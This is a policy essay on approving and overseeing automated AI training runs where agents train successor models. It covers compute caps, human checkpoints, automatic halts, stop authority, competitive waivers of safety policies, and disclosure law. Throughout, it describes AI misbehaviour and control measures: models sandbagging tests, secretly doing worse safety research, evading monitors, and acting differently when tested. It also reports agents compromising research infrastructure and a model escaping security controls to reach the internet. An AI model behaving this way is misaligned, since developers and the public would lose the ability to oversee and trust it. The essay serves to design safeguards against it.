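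The computing limit should be a total number of chip-hours, including those used for experiments, failed attempts and tests. A limit only on the number of chips would let the run go on indefinitely. Even a total does not limit how capable the new model becomes, because agents also improve the methods. In the RSP's example of doubled progress, methods improve 27-fold in a year, which is about 1.7-fold over 60 days (27^(60/365)). A chip-hour at the end of the run could then achieve what took 1.7 chip-hours at the start.

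A limit of one new generation lets people test each model before it starts building others. Without that limit, flaws can accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a flaw that the tests miss, and passes on any flaw it has. After five generations, the chance of at least one hidden flaw is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real risk could be higher, since a flawed model might also help test its successor.

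The approval should list the tools and access agents may have and prohibit everything else. Stix and colleagues suggest separating networks, limiting the share of critical code that a system can write by itself, and reviewing that code before anyone uses it. Agents should never be able to change the monitors, logs or limits. Given what OpenAI's agents did to its research infrastructure in July, a company should also have people try to break these restrictions before the run begins.

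The run has to wait for a person's decision at a few points. Strictly speaking, this makes it a series of automated stretches, and the approver consents to only one at a time. People cannot review everything. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The decisions to reserve for people are the ones that would be hard to undo, such as starting the main training run, changing what counts as a good score, or giving the new model access to other systems.

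Between those points, certain events should halt the run automatically. The approvers need to choose them beforehand, because the meaning of a warning sign is often unclear at the time. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. The events should be more specific than "worrying behaviour", such as a monitor that stops sending data, an unregistered job on the cluster, or a test score outside the range that staff had forecast. Unexpectedly low scores count too, since the model may be hiding what it can do.

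The computing cluster should enforce the expiry date. Stix and colleagues mention expiring authorisation tokens, which are digital passes that stop working on a set date. When the agents' passes expire, the cluster rejects their jobs, even if everyone has forgotten the date. Without such a mechanism, the run ends only when somebody decides to end it, and the people watching it most closely probably want it to continue. Approval periods should also get shorter as research speeds up. If the pace doubled again, 30 days would cover as much progress as 60 do now.

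The approval should name one person who is accountable for the run, normally the head of research. That person must keep the plan accurate, be reachable at any hour, and explain afterwards what happened. If they leave the company, the run should pause until someone else has read and signed the plan.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

After the first explosion on Piper Alpha, the neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Claymore's manager did not have permission to shut down from the company's onshore control centre, which had authority over both starting and stopping production.

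American rules for offshore oil separate the authority to stop work from the authority to start it. Since 2013, operators have had to let anyone on a platform stop work that creates an imminent danger, even if several people had to agree to start it. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform has determined that the danger is over.

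This arrangement suits automated training because wrongly starting a run can do much more harm than wrongly stopping one. A run that should not have started may produce a model with hidden aims, and that model may then help to build others. If someone stops a run unnecessarily, the company loses only some time, because training software regularly saves copies of the model and the run can resume from the latest one.

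But people often don't use the power to stop. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 of them. The New York Times reported that in a survey shortly before the accident, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that crews did this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

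That figure probably has more to do with experience than with fear. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that they can usually continue. Engineers who have watched 50 strange-looking runs turn out well would learn the same lesson. Giving more people the power to stop a run helps less than one might expect. If each of 20 engineers had a 3% chance of stopping a dangerous run, and they acted independently, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them stopped it. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because each would assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

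Money adds to the pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion, or about $54 million a day, for computing under short-term commitments. An engineer on a night shift might hesitate to leave even a small part of that computing idle based on a feeling that something was wrong. Senior managers face the same problem. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

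Anthropic staff can already report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not report to the RSO. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. These rules are useful, but an investigation takes time, and reporting a run does not give staff the power to stop it.

A company should let any engineer or safety researcher working on a run stop it alone, without having to prove that the run is dangerous. Managers should thank people for mistaken stops as well as correct ones, and should hold drills so that people have practised stopping a run before they need to do it. Automated monitors should also be able to stop the run, but only people should be able to restart it. Restarting should need the same consent as the original approval, because a head of research who could restart a run alone could immediately undo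 anyone's stop.

The company also has to decide what a stop covers. If a stop pauses only the main training job, agents could continue their side experiments. A full stop should freeze every job in the run and cancel the agents' passes, while the monitors and logs keep working. Staff should test the full stop before launch, including what happens if an agent tries to prevent it.

### When an AI has helped to write the evidence

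Agents may have produced most of the test results, summaries and explanations that an approver reads at a decision point. Stix and colleagues point out that a model that covertly pursues its own aims can undermine every other safety test, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers have also found models doing worse safety research than they were capable of, without disclosing it. A report from such a model could omit a crucial experiment even if every sentence in it were accurate.

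The RSP recommends very high standards of evidence at this stage but leaves open how a company would meet them.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that the developer would detect any reasoning about subversion. The list is a good agenda for a decision point, because the approver can ask how much of the support for each claim comes from people and how much from AI.

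The third claim is the hardest for people to check themselves. If staff closely read 300 of the agents' actions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the actions were bad. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100,000 were bad, they would have to read about 300,000. People can find common problems this way, but they would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage among millions of actions.

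The company has to rely on automated monitors to catch rare problems, so it should test them. Before the run, a few people could plant 20 known faults in code and logs, without telling the agents or the rest of the staff, and count how many the monitors report. If the monitors miss eight, the approver should not be reassured when they later report no problems. The test may overstate how well the monitors work, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may report planted faults more faithfully than real ones.

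People should gather some other evidence without the agents' help by writing a set of tests, keeping it on machines the agents cannot reach, and scoring the answers themselves. They should also confirm that each safeguard named in the approval is switched on, because gaps can go unnoticed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, which it had failed to notice at the time.

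Outside evaluators can provide evidence that neither the agents nor the research team produced. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine these four subjects. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Timing is also a problem. Two consecutive 60-day runs could fit within four months, so evaluators would need to be in place before the request arrives. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions. The approval could prevent this by stating which findings would halt the run.

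### A 60-day request from start to finish

Suppose the head of research at a company wants agents running on one of its models, A, to train A's successor, B. The agents would choose the design and the data, run the experiments, train B and test it. The run would start on March 1, 2027, and last 60 days. The approvers sign the following.

| Term | What the approval says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train one successor to Model A that is better at long programming tasks |
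| Computing | 14.4 million chip-hours in total (10,000 chips for 60 days), including experiments and tests |
| Generations | One; Model B may not help to design, train or test another model |
| Tools and access | A closed cluster with listed code and data; no internet, and no access to monitors, logs or limits |
| Human decisions | March 20, before the main training run; April 9, during it; and before anyone uses Model B |
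| Automatic halts | A monitor or log fails; an unregistered job appears; a test score leaves its forecast range; nobody answers a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| Expiry | The end of April 29, 2027 |
| Who answers for it | The head of research, by name, with a named deputy |

Suppose the March 20 checkpoint falls on a Saturday and the approvers have not finished reading the evidence. That night the cluster stops accepting the agents' jobs. On Sunday the head of research asks to continue until everyone is back, since the experiments went well and nobody expects a refusal. The answer has to be no, because this approval ends unless the approvers explicitly renew it.

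The approvers finish on Tuesday night, three days late. If the chips sat idle during the delay, the company has wasted 720,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the total. The expiry date stays the same, because extending it for every delay would give the people running the project less reason to get the evidence ready on time.

In a worse case, the cluster fails to stop, the agents start the main training run by themselves, and nobody notices until Monday morning. All work since Saturday night is then unapproved. Staff should stop the run, preserve the logs, go back to the copy saved on Saturday and find out why the halt failed. They should not keep the two days of work, even if it looks useful, because that would show everyone that the checkpoint was optional.

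**A surprising capability gain.** The safety team has written 200 hacking tasks that the agents cannot see. Model A solves 60. Staff forecast that B will solve about 80 by the end of its training, and under the approval, the run must halt if B solves more than 100. On March 31, with most of its training still to come, B solves 124, and the run halts. A model with a true success rate of 40%, as forecast for B, would solve more than 100 by luck less than 1% of the time, so the halt is unlikely to be due to chance.

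The gain may still not be real. The tasks may have leaked into the training data, or the scoring may be broken, so people write new tasks and mark the answers by hand. If they find a leak or a bug, they can fix it and ask the approvers to restart the run on the old terms. If the gain is real, the old terms no longer fit, because the approvers accepted a closed cluster strong enough to contain a programmer slightly better than A, and B may be able to break out of it. The head of research then needs a new approval with stronger containment, even though B may be the best model the company has made.

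The halt worked because A's score was low enough for B to score much higher. If A had already solved 195 of the 200 tasks, B could not have shown a large jump. Real approvals face this problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them.

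**A request for a second generation.** Suppose instead that there is no surprise and B is ready on April 19 after 11.5 million chip-hours, with 2.9 million chip-hours and ten days left. The head of research proposes letting B use the remaining time and computing to start on its successor, C. The company has already approved the computing, the cluster is secure, and B is a better researcher than A.

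The last of these is the reason to refuse. After people had tested A, the approvers agreed to let it do the research. Nobody has yet decided whether B may do any work. The unused chip-hours were for training B, and finishing early does not make them available for other work.

The agents could also repeat the request in a less obvious form, by proposing a "B 1.1" trained for a few more days on data that B wrote. The approval covers this too, because B would be helping to train another model, whatever its name.

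The head of research could have asked for two generations in February, but the approvers would have been judging B's work as a researcher before B existed. The new request can reuse most of the old paperwork, but it also has to include the results of people's own tests of B and a new forecast of what C will be able to do.

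## Waiving or rewriting the rule when competitors move ahead

Whoever can change the approval rule can, in effect, approve the training. If the approvers refuse to let Model B start training Model C, the head of research can wait until people have tested B, or ask the board to change the rule so that a second generation no longer needs approval. If the board agrees, work on C can start that afternoon without anyone overruling the approvers.

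A competitor's progress will usually be the most persuasive reason to amend the rule. If a rival is about to train its own Model C with weaker safeguards, waiting can seem more dangerous than going ahead. Anthropic made this kind of argument in February 2026, when it dropped its best-known safety promise.

### What Anthropic promised

In the first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. But as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their assessment for GovAI, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen even these restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

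The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also have to press the US government to act.

Anthropic made smaller amendments soon after a requirement had become awkward or just before one took effect. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days later than its three-month schedule allowed, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests, which is reasonable. On May 14, 2025, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its next security standard. The standard took effect eight days later, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the threats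 the standard addressed did not warrant that protection.

The most important change for automated training came in February 2026. At the time, the policy had a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Once a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own aims. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement for an affirmative case, leaving only a much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

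Anthropic's policy change shows how an amendment can remove an approval requirement that was about to apply. But Anthropic probably didn't rewrite its whole policy to avoid one document, especially since it published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway.

Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

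By July 8 the company had published four more versions, making five in 134 days. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Others reduced scrutiny. Since July, Anthropic has had to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

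### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem, in which no company can secure alone the result they would all prefer. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research.

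A second justification is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from implied promises to pause. According to Williams and Freund, in defending the rewrite he stresses how much effort the existing protections took, and argues that the highest level of security is not yet possible and that sufficient regulation does not look likely. He also considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block anything, because its authors can then be candid.

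That last point comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which rejects most of the defence and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old levels were useful because Anthropic had to either keep a demanding promise or openly admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, it mostly has to make a strong argument for safety, and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Because the company can also change the text at any time, Mowshowitz reads the policy as a plan that depends on trust.

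Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think the collective-action problem is real, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it is better to be honest about this than to retain a promise the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

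The argument about candour is a good reason to separate the people who assess the risk from the people who decide, so that the assessors can report bad news without worrying about what follows. It doesn't justify a process in which bad news has no consequences. An approval rule for automated training is also much less demanding than the old promise. Under that promise, a company might have had to stop for years, so it would look hard for a way out. Under an approval rule, a company that refuses one unattended run can still do the same run with people making the decisions.

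### An exception that is harder to get than an amendment

Anthropic's current policy has a sensible rule for exceptions. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

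The word "major" is the weak point. Anthropic must publish the comparison with competitors if it relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument, but it needs the extra approvals only if that argument plays a major role. Because the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, two executives who want to go ahead could write a report that rests mainly on good monitoring and mentions competitors only in support, and then approve it themselves.

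Amending the policy is even easier. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no vote. Anthropic must publish the new version, but can wait until the day it takes effect. If the trust refused to approve a risky run, the executives could propose deleting the clause that requires the trust's approval. The trust could try to replace directors who supported the deletion, but the run might start first. A company should require at least as much consent to change a rule as to make an exception to it.

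Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

- If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
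- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Mowshowitz points out that the commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. The first commitment would not apply because there is a close competitor, and the second would not apply because that competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to pause in this one, where competitive pressure would be greatest.

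### What other companies allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception with stricter conditions. If another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

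Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might no longer reach that level.

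| Company | What competitors have to do | What can change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Impose a high level of risk already | Whether it goes ahead despite that level of risk | Chief executive and RSO, plus board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Build or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires for that kind of risk | Chief executive or designee, advised by the SAG |
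| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protections | Whether it adopts some of its recommended protections | Not specified |
| Meta | Make the same catastrophe possible first | Whether its model counts as critical | Not specified |

OpenAI's conditions are the best of the four, and its requirement to stay more protective than the rival should at least slow a race to the bottom. But the leadership that wants to release a model can also decide that the conditions are met, and it decides on changes to the framework after hearing from the SAG. The use of Meta's version is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the company could apply it without announcing an exception.

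### Testing the argument from competition

Before accepting that a competitor makes a run necessary, an approver would need to know how close the competitor is, how good its safeguards are and whether it would slow down too. Public releases are a poor guide to how close it is. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. During that time, a competitor that judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated it. An approver could also overestimate a competitor that boasts about a model it has barely begun to train.

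The people who brief the approver about competitors may also want the run to go ahead. The approver should get a second assessment from someone with no stake in the run, and both assessments should be in writing so that people can later check how accurate they were. If executives have warned three times that a rival was a month ahead, and were wrong each time, the approver should give their fourth warning less weight.

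Every company can argue that its own run adds little to the risk its competitors already create. Suppose each of five companies is about to start a run with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But each company can say that the other four already create a 34% risk, so its own run adds less than 7 percentage points. With ten companies, the total rises to 65%, while each company's addition falls below 4 points. The argument therefore becomes more persuasive as the total risk grows. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, which would at least inform the public of the total risk.

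The argument for relaxing the rule when competitors move ahead works fairly well if the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding another one protects few people. But the argument is weak when a model might develop hidden aims and sabotage its successors, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make the company's own any safer. The main dangers of fully automated training are of this second kind, so an approver should be especially sceptical when someone cites competition as a reason to allow it.

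A company that holds back alone can still make the world less safe. Suppose a six-week delay would let a company improve its containment and cut the risk it poses from 4% to 2%. The delay does net harm only if it raises the risk from everyone else by more than about two percentage points. This could happen if a reckless competitor took the lead and misused it, or if the careful company lost the researchers and customers that pay for its safety work. Either is plausible over two years but much less likely over six weeks, so anyone who uses this argument should have to say how long a delay must be to do net harm.

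Delaying training can even slow competitors down if a company's security is too weak to stop a determined thief, because competitors would otherwise have a stronger model to steal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more positive reason to stay ahead, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A leading company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Amodei reports that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always became more interested in it. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses both admissions against the argument. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate,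 as Mowshowitz thinks, then getting the industry to adopt them does too little to make up for speeding it up. Amodei's account is a reason to remain a serious competitor, but it doesn't show that any particular training run has to start this month.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

The same essay, published on November 30, announced the most recent case of a company holding back. Anthropic delayed its next model and also paused releases. These measures cover different things, but some news reports described the delay and others the pause. The table mostly follows *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

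| Activity | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it until the filters against misuse improved |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it until staff had done more tests |
| Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait after training, as an experiment |
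| Smaller-scale internal research | Continued it |
| Models already on sale | Kept them available |

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the pause on general release, which would not stop an automated training run. The delay to pretraining is much more relevant, but it covers one large run. Anthropic said the smaller-scale research would let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Nothing in the announcement would stop agents from running small experiments without supervision in the meantime.

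The company is also using the delay for safety work, without which the delay would only postpone the risk. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and cleaning its training data.

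It is less clear who made the decision. Amodei announced it on the company's behalf, and neither Rojas nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions a vote by the board or the trust. Under the RSP, Anthropic can pause in any circumstances, so the executives would not have needed a vote. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the delay.

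Letting executives hold back without a vote is sensible, for the same reason that stopping a run should be easier than starting one. But they may also be able to end the delay without a vote. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition for extending it: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If "we" means the executives who want the next model, the January decision will be an ordinary approval by the people with the most to gain from it. Anthropic could make the delay much more credible by announcing in advance who will decide and what evidence they will need.

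Anthropic's delay doesn't fit the prediction that competitors will race ahead of any company that slows down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors didn't punish the company either.

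This is weak evidence, though. OpenAI first slowed down because of its own incident, before Anthropic's announcement, and one morning's share price is a poor guide to the effects of a six-week delay, let alone a six-month one. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens a company's competitive position.

Anthropic's critics have been asking for much more than its delay. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to include every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. Anthropic's delay is about a quarter as long, covers only Anthropic, and ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Nolan reports that in November, shortly before the delay, a coalition organised by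 the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei responds to demands for a general pause by calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise has the same weakness as the old commitment to pause, since the people who would have to stop also decide whether the condition is met.

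### Protecting the rule

A company can make its approval rule harder to weaken in several ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is a notice period. If a change took effect 30 days after publication, employees, trustees and regulators could object before any training run relied on it. OpenAI already has to give 21 days' notice before restricting its foundation's powers. A notice period only delays a change, but many bad amendments probably depend on being passed quickly.

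A supermajority requirement lets a smaller group of directors block a change. On a full Anthropic board of seven, the trust elects up to four directors. If the other three support a change, it needs one trust-elected director's vote to pass by simple majority, two if five votes are required, and three if six are required. But a few directors could also block a necessary correction, so the higher requirement should apply only to changes that loosen the rule. If the head of safety says that a change loosens the rule, the board should treat it that way.

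Anthropic already publishes its reasons and a list of changes for each amendment, but companies tend to describe changes in general terms. They should also have to say which current or planned models would have faced a stricter requirement under the old wording. In February 2026, Anthropic's statement would have had to discuss Opus 4.6 and its successors.

The most useful safeguard is to require a different approver for exceptions. Mowshowitz wants the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust all to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, whatever the argument for it, and would also give technical staff vetoes. Requiring all of this may be too much for every new model, but it suits a first fully automated run. The company would also not have to decide whether marginal risk had played a "major" role.

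An exception is usually safer than an amendment, because it can apply to a single run and then expire. If a competitor is about to do something dangerous, the company could ask the board and the trust for an exception within days, and the rule would still apply to the next request. A rule without exceptions would probably be less safe, because executives who could not get one openly would have a strong reason to redefine the run so that the rule doesn't cover it.

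No amendment should apply to a run that someone has already proposed. Similarly, the US Constitution lets members of Congress change their pay, but the change takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. The head of research could still argue that second generations no longer need approval, but even if the company amended the rule, Model C would need approval because it had already been proposed.

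All of these protections also need to apply to the amendment procedure. Otherwise the board could abolish the notice period and change the approval rule on the same day.

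## What outsiders must be told, and whether they should decide

A board can weaken its approval rule in an afternoon, and people outside the company may not learn of the change until the training run is over. A few laws and voluntary promises give outsiders some information about how companies train their models. Some politicians, campaigners and company leaders want outsiders to have the final say as well.

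People tend to call all of this oversight, but the word covers four arrangements that give outsiders very different amounts of power. Take the 60-day run in which agents train Model B, starting on March 1, 2027:

- With notice after the fact, a public agency learns in May that the run took place.
- With notice beforehand, the agency learns in February. It can ask questions, but the run starts on March 1 whatever it thinks of the answers.
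- With outside review, independent specialists read the plan and the evidence and give an opinion, which the company can reject.
- With outside permission, the run can't start until somebody who doesn't work for the company agrees.

A company can give generous notice, invite several reviewers and still make the whole decision itself.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2,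 2026. Europe's deadlines for reporting incidents come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Law | Who must be told | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal use | The same office | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
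| SB 53, framework | The public | A material change to the company's safety framework | 30 days after the change | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, notification | European Commission | A model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, or the company knows it will | Two weeks | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
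| EU AI Act, incidents | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these duties makes a company ask permission, and none of them applies because a run is automated.

The most relevant disclosure duty is California's, which covers internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of that risk. A company that sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter could start a 60-day run on April 1, finish on May 30 and first mention it to the state on June 30. The company would have to summarise the risk, but would not have to say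 who approved the run.

The duty to report incidents is faster but narrow. Most of California's categories apply only after someone has died or been injured. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could well happen during automated training. But the company is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and it may learn of the deception only through the monitoring that the deception was meant to evade.

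California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's short-term computing alone cost about $54 million a day in the third quarter, so the maximum fine for one violation would pay for roughly 27 minutes of it. A European fine could be much larger, up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

The European duty to notify comes closest to requiring advance notice, because a company planning a large run usually knows beforehand that it will pass 10²⁵ operations. But the notice covers the model's size, not whether people will make any decisions while it trains. The act is also aimed at models that reach the European market, so an American company may not have to tell the Commission about Model B if it uses the model only internally, to help train Model C.

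Much of this information goes only to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law, which is reasonable, since they may describe security weaknesses. The state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, starting in 2027.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating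 ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and leaves room for later legislation.

Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies in the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

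If a company has a written approval rule, an auditor could still help by checking whether every large run followed it. Without such a rule, an auditor might confirm that the company followed its procedures for a run that nobody had to approve. The government could make useful checks much more likely by including an approval rule in the January standards.

### What companies disclose by choice

Anthropic's voluntary promises go further than the law in some respects. Under its 30-day rule for unusually risky internal models, Anthropic notifies outsiders only after the fact, but it gives its analysis to the public as well as to officials.

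Anthropic has also set rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Its reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they publish their opinion of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

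These are good rules, with one weakness. Anthropic will avoid reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on companies like itself, which would permit a reviewer that gets 80% of its income from such companies.

This review schedule suits a periodic report better than a training run. Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If the executives approved a 60-day run along with the report, the public might not see the reviewers' objections until day 37. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the trust see the report. For automated training, the review should finish before the run starts.

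An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, can see problems much sooner. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed this arrangement for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

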